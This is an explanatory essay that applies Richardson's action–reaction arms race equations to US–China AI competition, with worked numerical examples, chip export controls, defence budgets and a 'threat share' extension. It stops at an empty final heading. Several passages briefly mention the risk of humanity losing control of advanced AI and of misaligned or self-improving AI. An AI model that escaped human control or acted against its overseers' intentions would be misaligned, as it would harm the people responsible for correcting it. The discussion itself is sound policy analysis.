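# How AI Capability Differs from a Weapons Stockpile in Arms Race Models

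## Richardson's equations and what they assume about an armament

An arms race is a lasting competition between hostile powers to acquire military capability. Its best-known mathematical description is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and meteorologist. In his equations, each side builds arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has to maintain. Models with this structure are called action–reaction models.

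Some recent work applies this structure to artificial intelligence (AI). *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses two Richardson-type equations to model a contest between AI attack and AI defence, with a boundary that separates containment from runaway growth. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, measures a country's AI power by its total computing power and notes that an arms race might follow once decision-makers focus on their adversaries' strength. Whether AI can replace warships in such models depends on the properties that Richardson's equations require an armament to have.

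Richardson was a Quaker and a pacifist who wanted to find the causes of war in order to prevent it. He began writing those causes down as systems of equations while driving ambulances in France for the Friends' Ambulance Unit during the First World War. According to the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport's encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, he thought of war as something close to a force of nature, over which individuals have little control, and deliberately left out diplomacy and strategy. His equations describe, in his own words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, wrote that treating large groups as deterministic is a caricature, though an instructive one.

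### The two equations

For two countries, A and B, with levels of arms x and y, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the upper line, dx/dt is the speed at which A's level of arms changes, and the right-hand side contains three influences on that speed. The lower line has the same three influences for B, with its own constants.

Richardson defined the model's state variables, x and y, only loosely. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that they may measure military spending, the number of warships or warheads, or a quality such as missile accuracy. He considers this a strength because the model fits many settings, and a weakness because nobody can test the model without first deciding what x measures.

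The term ky is A's reaction to B, where the reaction coefficient k is the rate at which A builds for each unit that B has. If k is 0.1 a year and B has 50 warships, B's fleet alone prompts A to add five ships a year. Richardson called k and l "defence coefficients" because he had fear in mind as the motive. Smith's historical example is Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

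The term −ax slows A's build-up in proportion to the armament A already has. In *Arms and Insecurity*, the book that brought the model to a wide audience after his death, Richardson described a and b as standing for the "fatigue and expense" of keeping up defences. In his 1951 article, he mentioned an objection to the cost of rearmament and considerable grumbling about it. The fatigue coefficient a therefore covers both budget limits and political resistance from the people who have to pay, and this resistance doubles when the force doubles. In *Arms Races*, a short teaching paper, Raine, Burghes and Borrie (2008) suggest that this restraint works on the timescale of a national parliament, which would make a about 0.2 per year for a five-year parliament.

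Smith lists two other ways to read the same term. The coefficient a may measure how quickly a government adjusts towards a level of arms it wants, or it may measure bureaucratic inertia. The algebra is the same in all three cases, but the choice matters for AI. If a stands for expense, an armament that paid for itself would remove the restraint, but a government building towards a target would slow down as it got near, whatever the arms cost.

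The last term, g, is grievance, the build-up that would happen whatever the level of arms on either side. It represents feelings about the political situation, such as resentment of a treaty, and can be negative when a country is content.

### When the race comes to rest

A resting point is a pair of levels at which neither side builds further. The two equations have a stable one, to which the levels return after a disturbance, if

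ab > kl

To see why, suppose that A acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it. B builds in response until its own fatigue stops it, by which time it has l/b more units than before. A then adds k/a units for each of those, so the original extra unit leads A to add kl/(ab) more. If that number is less than one, each round of reaction is smaller than the last and the build-up dies out, but if it is more than one, the rounds grow and the build-up becomes a runaway. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, describe the condition for stability as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

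The grievances g and h do not appear in the condition, so they affect where the resting point lies but not whether the levels settle there. Richardson was troubled that, when kl is greater than ab, two content countries, with g and h negative, can still race each other without limit if their levels start high enough. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes his suspicion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, which in the model's terms means that observers mistake a large k for a large g.

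### A worked example

Take two identical sides, each with a = 0.3, k = 0.1 and g = 2. Time runs in years, and the unit of arms can be anything. The condition holds, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is greater than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For identical sides the resting point has a simple formula:

g/(a − k) = 2/(0.3 − 0.1) = 10

Each side's arms level off at 10 units. At that level, each side adds 1 unit a year in response to its rival's arms and 2 out of grievance, but cuts 3 because of fatigue.

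If both sides start from nothing, each has 6.3 units after five years, 8.6 after ten and 9.8 after twenty. An unequal start doesn't change where they end up. If one side starts at 20 and the other at zero, after five years they are already at about 11.4 and 8.6.

Without any reaction to each other (k = 0), the two sides would still arm because of their grievances, and would stop at 6.7. The rivalry accounts for the remaining third of the 10 units. That share grows quickly as k approaches a:

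| Reaction coefficient k | Level at which each side rests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 40 |
| 0.29 | 200 |
| 0.3 | none: both sides add 2 units a year indefinitely |
| 0.4 | none: growth speeds up without limit |

Suppose the two sides are resting at 10 when something alarms them both and k jumps from 0.1 to 0.4, while their grievances and the cost of arms stay the same. Each side at first adds 3 units a year, and the pace rises with the levels. They reach 29 units after five years, 62 after ten and 202 after twenty. The formula for the resting point now gives −20, which makes no sense as a number of warships. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) does give negative levels a meaning, by subtracting trade and other co-operation from threats.

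The table also shows that near the threshold, a small change in k greatly changes the resting level. Raising k from 0.25 to 0.29 increases it fivefold, and no one could measure a reaction coefficient that finely for real countries.

Richardson tried to measure the balance of reaction and fatigue using the military budgets of two alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Together the four countries spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase rose from under £6 million to just over £50 million. If the two alliances had the same coefficients, a plot of the yearly increase against the total should be a straight line with slope k − a. The points lay very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. By this estimate, reaction was much stronger than fatigue, and Europe was in a runaway arms race.

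Richardson's equations fit strikingly well, but to only four data points. Rapoport was unimpressed, given so few points and so many constants that Richardson was free to choose. Smith adds that the same pattern of growth could equally come from causes inside each country, such as a military industry pushing for orders, or from both sides responding to a third party. Gleditsch (2020), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, counts the dispute over internal causes as one of the two major debates to come out of the arms race literature. Later attempts to estimate the equations have not settled it. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence that stable equations of this type describe real military spending. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

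That record makes the equations a weak tool for forecasting AI competition or anything else. They are more useful for making a disagreement precise. Someone who thinks AI competition differs from a naval race has to identify which term changes, and can then work out how much the change matters.

### Five assumptions about an armament

Richardson's equations rest on assumptions about armaments that are easy to overlook because warships fit them so well. Five of these assumptions matter when x stands for AI.

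The first assumption is that arms serve only to confront the rival, so all of B's level, y, enters A's equation as a threat. This fits Richardson's account of motives, in which countries arm in peacetime to overawe possible enemies but in fact provoke them to prepare. An AI system that helps plan a military operation may also write software for a bank, so perhaps only part of a rival's AI should count as a threat.

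The equations also treat each side as a single decision-maker. Intriligator (1964), in *Some simple models of arms races*, makes this explicit by assuming two contenders, each with one policy variable, its stock of weapons. A side can include several countries, and Richardson added up the budgets of allies, but in the usual military case a government orders the arms and pays for them. Private companies, however, build most of the leading AI systems, and they may be responding more to one another's products than to any foreign state.

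The equations also assume that each side knows how much the other has, because the y in A's equation is B's actual level at that moment. This was a tolerable simplification for the years before 1914, for which Richardson could use published budgets, and later versions of the model relax it a little by letting each side react after a delay. But an AI company may use a powerful model internally for months before a rival learns that it exists.

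In Richardson's equations, the term ax always has a minus sign because a side's existing arms are a financial burden and never bring in money that it could spend on more arms. AI differs because customers pay to use it, so the income from existing systems may finance the next ones.

Finally, Richardson's equations assume that owning arms does not make further arms easier to build. Ten battleships do not help a shipyard build an eleventh, and in the equations a side's existing arms can only slow its buildup. Smith reports a 1999 argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that new military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition yields more than the one before, should mean the end of Richardson's approach. Under increasing returns there can be several resting points, some at high levels of arms and some at low levels, and arms control might move two countries from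 a high one to a low one. The stronger side also tends to pull further ahead in its chosen technology, which gives the weaker side a reason to switch to a different one. AI may have unusually direct increasing returns, since a system that can write code and run experiments may speed up work on its successor.

Income from existing AI, help with research, and fatigue all depend on a side's own level. The own-level coefficient n combines them and equals the gains from reinvestment and research minus fatigue. Richardson's original model has no such gains, so n = −a, or −0.3 in the worked example. If the gains were larger than fatigue, n would be positive, and a side's AI would keep growing even without a rival to react to.

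## The case that AI rivalry is an arms race

Those who see AI rivalry as an arms race argue that the United States and China respond to each other much as hostile powers once did when building warships. Both governments regard AI as decisive for national power, each cites the other's moves to justify its own, and both hurry for fear of falling behind. On this view, AI may change the size of k and the other coefficients, but the form of Richardson's equations stays the same.

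### How governments explain their moves

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening, President Donald Trump expresses the reaction term when he writes that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" because global competitors "race to exploit these technologies". The plan predicts, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over".

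The plan also contains something close to a written reaction rule. In the full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House instructs the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to compare their use of AI with that of rival security establishments, keep the comparison up to date, and adapt their own programmes to the result. This procedure corresponds to the term ky, although it covers only the security agencies' use of AI, not the building of models or data centres.

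The comparison with weapons predates the plan. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. MeriTalk reported that this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission also judged the United States and China "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

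The White House compares AI to the space race, which had a finishing point, as did the Manhattan Project. Richardson's arms race equations include no such point. A government that expects the first country with AGI to win outright may react to how close its rival is to AGI, even if the rival has built little so far. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses no single definition of a race, and several of its contributors have in mind a contest to reach some undefined weapon.

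For the Chinese side, Ferguson cites an article in which Chen Yixin, the head of State Security, called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. Ferguson considers Beijing's insecurity rational, since the United States is likely to reach AGI first. He adds that press reports probably exaggerated the role of AI in the American war against Iran but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries.

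### Chip controls as move and countermove

The clearest exchange concerns the chips that train and run AI. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for shipping cutting-edge chips to China, which it would refuse by default. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a year later the Commerce Department put 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips on a trade blacklist, so that chip factories needed a licence to supply them.

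Chinese companies found ways around the controls. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in favour of stricter rules, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. It also cites another estimate that chips Chinese firms rent abroad supply about a quarter. In November 2026 *The New York Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security had made evading the controls a national priority.

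American officials responded to the evasion by tightening controls on chips. In January 2025 they proposed worldwide rules on access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, justified the rules partly by citing "serious circumvention". Trump rescinded them (CNAS, 2025), but the tightening resumed. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that sales to Chinese companies' foreign units also need a licence, although a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this only clarified rules from 2023. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to top chips bound for overseas data centres that serve large Chinese clients.

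China's longer-term answer is to make its own chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on what the commission calls China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Ferguson notes that China cannot yet make advanced chips cheaply or at scale because it lacks access to the most advanced lithography machines. It is hard to say how much of the effort is a reaction. A country might also want a chip industry for commercial reasons, and that part of the effort would belong in the grievance term.

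Export controls also hold a rival back without adding to one's own arms, an effect that Richardson's equations leave out. The *AI Sovereignty* model includes it. In the model, a country may respond to a threatening rival by expanding its own supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, and the rival may try to degrade those resources. The paper's examples include Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026.

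Suppose, in the worked example, that A imposes controls that slow B's build-up by 0.1 units a year for every unit B has. This acts as extra fatigue for B, raising b from 0.3 to 0.4. B then settles at 7.3 units instead of 10, and A, with less to react to, settles at 9.1. But B may resent the controls and work harder to do without A's technology. If this raises B's grievance h from 2 to 3, it cancels the effect of the controls, and both sides settle at exactly 10 again.

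The American decision to allow sales of advanced chips to China fits the arms-race account badly. The Action Plan promised to deny adversaries advanced computing power (WorldECR, 2025). Less than five months later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the change into effect in January 2026, and regulators later approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips. Britain probably would not have licensed battleship sales to Germany in 1912, even for a quarter of the revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes such loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

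### Changes of policy and calls for change

The chip controls changed what companies could legally sell, and Chinese firms changed where they trained their models. Many other supposed reactions are only recommendations. The commission's call for a new Manhattan Project was advice that Congress was free to ignore. In August 2026 the commission urged Congress to write a national data strategy, after describing how China collects industrial data for AI. The headline of a Chinese report on the proposal, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), ends, roughly, "China has every advantage, so we must do it too". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate state strategy and recommended building an American alternative.

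Fear of falling behind seems to have weakened American safety policy. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. He told reporters the order might get in the way of the American lead over China. Ferguson, who recounts the episode, also cites reports that opposition from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks caused the delay, so the rivalry may have been only part of the reason. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June.

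In an essay for the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. Kreps, however, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she sees a greater danger in a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI.

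These moves show that each side pays attention to the other and sometimes changes its rules in response. But none of them is a case of a government raising its budget because its rival had done so, which is the usual test for an arms race and the kind of evidence Richardson used.

### Models of an AI race

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint, takes inspiration from Richardson and from economic models of technological competition. It follows five countries month by month. Each has a development level p and an investment level q, which determine its return R, its cost C and its share M of the world market:

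R = 10,000 × p × e^(1−q), up to a cap of 1 billion

C = 10 × p × e^q

M = R ÷ (the sum of all countries' returns)

p next month = p × (1 + 0.1M + 0.05q)

Countries react through investment. A country with less than 10% of the market raises q by a random 0.1 to 0.3 each month, while one with more than 30% changes it by at most 0.1 in either direction. Those in between raise it by up to 0.2. Once a country's return passes 900 million, its development grows by 20% a month, while development in countries still below 700 million grows by 10%. A country with a large enough loss has a one-in-ten chance of dropping out each month.

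These rules keep little of Richardson's model. Countries respond to their market share rather than to a military threat, so the same equations could describe car makers. A country's existing AI also doesn't slow its further growth, because the own-level coefficient n is positive. At q = 1 with a 30% market share, development grows by 8% a month, or about 2.5-fold in a year. Cost affects only the chance that a country drops out, and below the cap it does not exceed the return until q reaches about 4. The return formula also doesn't match the preprint's description of returns as growing with investment, since raising q from 1 to 2 at a given level of development cuts the return by 63%.

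In ten simulated runs, the United States reached the cap on returns every time, China nine times and Germany seven times, while India and Russia never did. The preprint calls reaching the cap "domination", although two or three countries dominated at once in every run. Every constant in the equations is an assumption. Since all five countries follow the same rules, their ranking comes from their starting values and chance, and is not evidence of who is likely to lead in reality.

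*AI Sovereignty* stays closer to Richardson's model, because a rival's strength directly prompts a country to build. But while Richardson's fatigue term slows a side from the first unit of arms, AI in the paper's model grows quickly at first and levels off only as electricity, water, chips or skilled workers run short. Foreign suppliers can delay that leveling off.

### Whether both sides are racing

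Ferguson sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, both limited only by financial and physical constraints. The constraints he lists include whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years, and a public backlash that blocked or delayed at least 48 American projects in 2025. These resemble the expense and public complaints that Richardson's fatigue term represents.

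Ferguson's main worry is that China might act before the American lead grows. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the chipmaker on which the American advantage in computing power depends. Richardson's equations do not cover such a move, because in them a side that falls behind can only build faster. Because of this risk, Ferguson wants an arms control agreement soon, and he argues that China needs one because it is behind.

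Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. Warships don't pose the third danger. If governments took it seriously, it would act as extra fatigue, because it grows as a side's own AI becomes more capable. But Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

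They also doubt that the race has begun. In their view, China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. They warn that China may feel compelled to join if that talk takes hold.

The worked example shows how much depends on China's response. Suppose that A reacts strongly to B, with k = 0.4, and B does not react to A, with l = 0. B settles at 6.7 units and A at 15.6. Raising k further would raise A's level but could not cause a runaway, because kl would still be zero. With k at 0.4, a runaway requires l to exceed 0.225. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, American alarm has so far mainly raised American levels, and the larger danger is that it will also raise l by making China react more strongly.

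These accounts can't show which side of that threshold the real rivalry is on, because none of them estimates k or l for AI. The 2024 preprint assumes values for its constants, *AI Sovereignty* presents a diagram with no equations, and Ferguson, like Rendall and colleagues, argues from public statements, policies and historical parallels. Richardson could at least calculate k − a from only a few years of military budgets. The history of chip controls is good evidence that k and l are above zero, but it can't show whether they are large enough to outweigh the brakes.

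## The case that AI is a general-purpose technology and not an armament

With chip controls, two governments have reacted to each other's technology, which is not quite the same as reacting to each other's weapons. Critics of the arms-race comparison regard AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention, such as electricity, that is used throughout the economy. If they are right, most of a rival's AI is no more a military danger than most of its power stations, and applying Richardson's equations to all of it overstates the reaction.

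### AI compared with electricity

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, sorts technologies by what people design them to do. Telephones connect people and missiles damage targets, but electricity has no single purpose and goes into thousands of products. He places AI with electricity and the combustion engine. His example is image recognition. People use it to tag holiday photographs, and the American military's Project Maven used it for the same underlying task in analysing drone video.

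In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their industries, and expects the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses that raise productivity. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

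*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, suggests two reasons why the comparison with an arms race persists. The United States and China are rivals, and the leading AI companies, which are American and Chinese, are competing for market share, so people can easily mistake the companies' contest for one between states. According to the essay, this mistake harms every other country because it makes AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. The essay argues that these countries would do better to find the weak points in their own supply chains.

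The comparison with electricity is only partly reassuring, because a general-purpose technology can also be a threat, though a slower one than an armament. Scharre himself notes that between 1830 and 1890 output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. By 1900 Europe had 62% of the world's manufacturing, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of its land. Countries without steam engines and textile mills had good reason to worry about countries that had them, even though these were not armaments.

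### Wallace's definition of an arms race

Scharre's main argument is about military spending. He takes his definition of an arms race from Michael Wallace's 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation*. By this definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of military competition between them rather than domestic forces. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies.

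Wallace considered 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, a normal growth rate for military spending. In an arms race, he wrote, the rate is above 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, but Scharre finds that unusually rapid growth is a common criterion.

He accepts that the United States and China arguably have comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but he thinks AI fails the test on spending. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but he argues that including it would weaken the case for an arms race, since most of it does not go into weapons.

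Those figures are now out of date. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, requests $58.5 billion for AI and for a command network that AI supports. That is 4% of the total request of $1,450 billion and nearly twelve times Scharre's figure, or growth of 42% a year. The two figures cover different things, though, because the new one includes data centres and command systems as well as research. It also includes $46 billion, to be spread over several years, for a government-owned "AI Arsenal" of computing centres. The department says this is part of an effort "to win the AI arms race".

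Congress may never approve most of the money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that needs a separate act of Congress. Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (2026) reports that House Republicans offered only $60 billion for defence in July, and that the Senate held no vote before the midterm elections. A week later, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Without the $46 billion, the AI request falls to $12.5 billion, or about 1.1% of the remaining budget, which is not far above the share Scharre found.

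But a share of the budget is not a growth rate, and Wallace's definition concerns the growth of military spending as a whole. The totals give a different impression:

| US defence budget | Total, $ billion | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, actual | 861.9 | – |
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | 1,009.1 | 17% |
| Fiscal 2027, request without the $350 billion package | 1,100 | 9% |
| Fiscal 2027, full request | 1,450 | 44% |

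These growth rates are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation would have to exceed 6% to bring the 2026 figure below Wallace's threshold. Whether the 2027 figure is above the threshold depends on Congress.

It is harder to say that rivalry with China causes the growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies record spending by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also points to thin stocks of munitions after the year's military operations. Rogers said Venezuela and Iran had created a hole in the budget. The $350 billion package includes about $36 billion for barracks, other facilities and school vouchers. A war with Iran and a backlog of repairs can push spending past 10% without any competition between comparable powers. China publishes no comparable figure for military AI,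 so outsiders cannot check whether both countries' spending on it is growing abnormally at the same time.

The growth is clearer for drones, which are plainly armaments. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* put the fiscal 2026 request for autonomous systems at $13.4 billion. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54 billion, although $39.2 billion of that also depends on the stalled package.

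AI software has fared worse. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered every national security agency to adopt AI faster, but the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed included no dedicated money for the software, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Military commands mostly buy such software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had depleted them. Lackey's company sells this software and would benefit from a dedicated fund. Still, Richardson's fatigue term seems to apply to military AI in this case, whatever happens in the commercial market.

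### What the spending test can miss

Even a clear failure of Wallace's test would not show that Richardson's equations are wrong for AI, because growth can be normal while the reaction coefficient is well above zero. The four countries in Richardson's pre-war data increased their combined spending by about 3% in the first year and about 21% in the last, so Wallace's threshold would have missed the start of that runaway. In the worked example, where both sides start from nothing and k is 0.1, after ten years their arms are growing by only about 3% a year, yet rivalry accounts for a third of the level at which they will settle.

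Scharre does think that countries react to one another's AI. He describes the situation as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. He expects countries to react more by changing how their militaries use AI than by changing their budgets. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions to gain speed, the other may feel it has to do the same, and both may end up with less control over a war.

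They may also rush their testing. Scharre cites as a precedent the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

### A competition without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson object to the word "race" itself. They argue that the space race had an obvious end, a flag on the Moon, whereas countries can go on accumulating AI capabilities indefinitely. Rivals copy advances quickly, so a lead brings little lasting reward. To win for good, a country would have to use a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, by conquering it, by destroying its capacity for AI research and monitoring it afterwards, or by threatening it with annihilation. Even very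 advanced AI might not make this possible, since many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an attacker could disrupt.

They find the economic case for a race even weaker. Customers can switch between AI models on price or convenience, and unlike a telephone network, a model gains little from having many users. They conclude that an American lead is worth having, but no more than a lead in other global industries. The exception they take most seriously is AI that improves itself, though they doubt that even this would give a lasting lead.

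The argument that AI development has no finish line weakens the White House's comparison with the space race. It weakens Richardson's model much less, because that model has no finish line either. Its variables, x and y, can fairly be described as measuring each side's open-ended accumulation of dangerous capabilities.

Like Rendall and colleagues, Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may create one. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive, and each new round of spending seems to confirm the danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already said that moving too slowly with military AI is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In Richardson's terms, such talk could raise the reaction coefficient. It could also persuade a government to treat more of its rival's AI as a threat.

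### The threat share

The general-purpose view needs only a small change to Richardson's equations. Let θ, the threat share, be the part of B's AI that A regards as a military danger. A's equation becomes:

dx/dt = kθy − ax + g

If θ = 1, A responds to all of B's AI, as it would to all of B's warships. If θ = 0, A ignores B's AI and builds only for the reasons that g covers, including commercial demand.

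If both sides have the same θ, the resting point is g/(a − kθ). In the worked example, θ = 0.5 gives:

2/(0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 2/0.25 = 8

Each side settles at 8 units instead of 10. If neither side reacted to the other, each would settle at 6.7, so rivalry now accounts for a sixth of the level, down from a third.

The threat share matters much more when the two sides react strongly:

| Threat share θ | Resting level with k = 0.1 | Resting level with k = 0.4 |
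|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.25 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 8.7 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8.9 | none |
| 1 | 10 | none |

With k = 0.4, an arms race between two sides levels off if each sees half of the other's AI as a threat, but keeps escalating if each sees three-quarters of it that way. The general-purpose view could therefore determine whether a rivalry stabilizes, provided that governments adopt that view and keep it.

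Nobody could work out θ from data on how fast two countries build, because k and θ affect that speed only through their product, kθ. A government that reacts mildly to all of its rival's AI can behave exactly like one that reacts strongly to a small part of it. The distinction still matters for policy, because a fearful government may find it hard to lower k but might lower θ if it had good evidence that its rival was using AI mainly in banks and hospitals.

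### How civilian AI becomes military

Such evidence would go out of date quickly. A country cannot turn a merchant fleet into battleships in a few months, but it can give its soldiers a commercial AI model almost as soon as a company releases it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is designed to supply the latest American commercial models to the whole department.

Project Maven has followed the same path, growing from a tool for analysing drone video into the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon is requesting $2.3 billion for the system and a related targeting network. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly ran Claude, a general-purpose model that Anthropic also sells to businesses. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that the company's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a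 school. A foreign government has little hope of measuring θ if even the model's maker cannot tell how an army is using it.

Hacking requires even less conversion, since a model that can find and repair flaws in a bank's software may also be able to exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations to secure their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Mythos was built as a general model, and the same copy could be a defensive tool or a weapon, depending on the user.

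The worked example shows why a worried government might not wait for its rival to convert civilian AI. With a at 0.3, a side that starts building closes only about a quarter of the gap to its new level in the first year, if its rival's level doesn't change. If B can convert its civilian AI within months, A's response will come too late unless A has already reacted to all of B's AI. The cautious choice for A is therefore to set θ near 1, even if B uses very little of its AI for military purposes.

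Suppose both sides have k = 0.4 and θ = 0.5, and are resting at 20 units. A then raises its threat share, θ, to 1, while B's stays at 0.5. The new resting point is 140 units for A and 100 for B, although they would take many decades to approach it. B's threat share can then rise only slightly, to about 0.56, before there is no resting point.

One reason to set θ lower is that a country can have a model without knowing how to fight with it. Horowitz recalls that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies instead turned carriers into mobile airfields. Horowitz also leaves open the possibility that the most important military uses of AI will come from specialised defence research, in which case civilian AI would reveal less about a country's military strength.

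Both points are sensible, but they may not reassure a government that has to plan for the worst. The Pentagon plans for its AI Arsenal to draw on commercial computing in a surge, so a Chinese planner has good reason to count American commercial data centres as part of the arsenal.

### Trade as negative armament

A rival's AI can also bring benefits, which θ leaves out, because it can fall to zero but not below. Richardson went further in 1938, when he subtracted trade and other co-operation from threats. One simple way to apply his idea is to let A react to B's level minus a fixed amount of trade, T:

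dx/dt = k(y − T) − ax + g

If T is 4 units for both sides in the original example, with k at 0.1, each side settles at 8 instead of 10. Halving θ gives the same result, but trade of this kind is weaker protection because −kT is a constant. It works like a smaller grievance and does not affect whether a resting point exists.

Benefits that grow with the rival's AI would have a larger effect. If B's better models also give A's companies better tools, a benefit share can be subtracted from the threat share, θ. With k = 0.4, a threat share of 0.5 and a benefit share of 0.25 leave a net share of 0.25, and both sides level off at 10 instead of 20. If the benefit share were larger than the threat share, A would build less as B built more.

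According to a Bennett School essay, components make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods, and every country's AI depends on parts from abroad. The essay also describes how the United States uses its control of key infrastructure to punish countries that do not comply with it. A country that relies on its rival for chips or models gains from the trade but also gives the rival a way to hurt it. The House Homeland Security Committee saw China's open-weight models as this kind of risk, although American companies can use them freely.

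In the example with k = 0.4, a government that took this view would add the 0.25 to the threat share instead of subtracting it. The net share would be 0.75, and if both sides did the same, neither would ever stop building.

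## The case that AI growth feeds on itself

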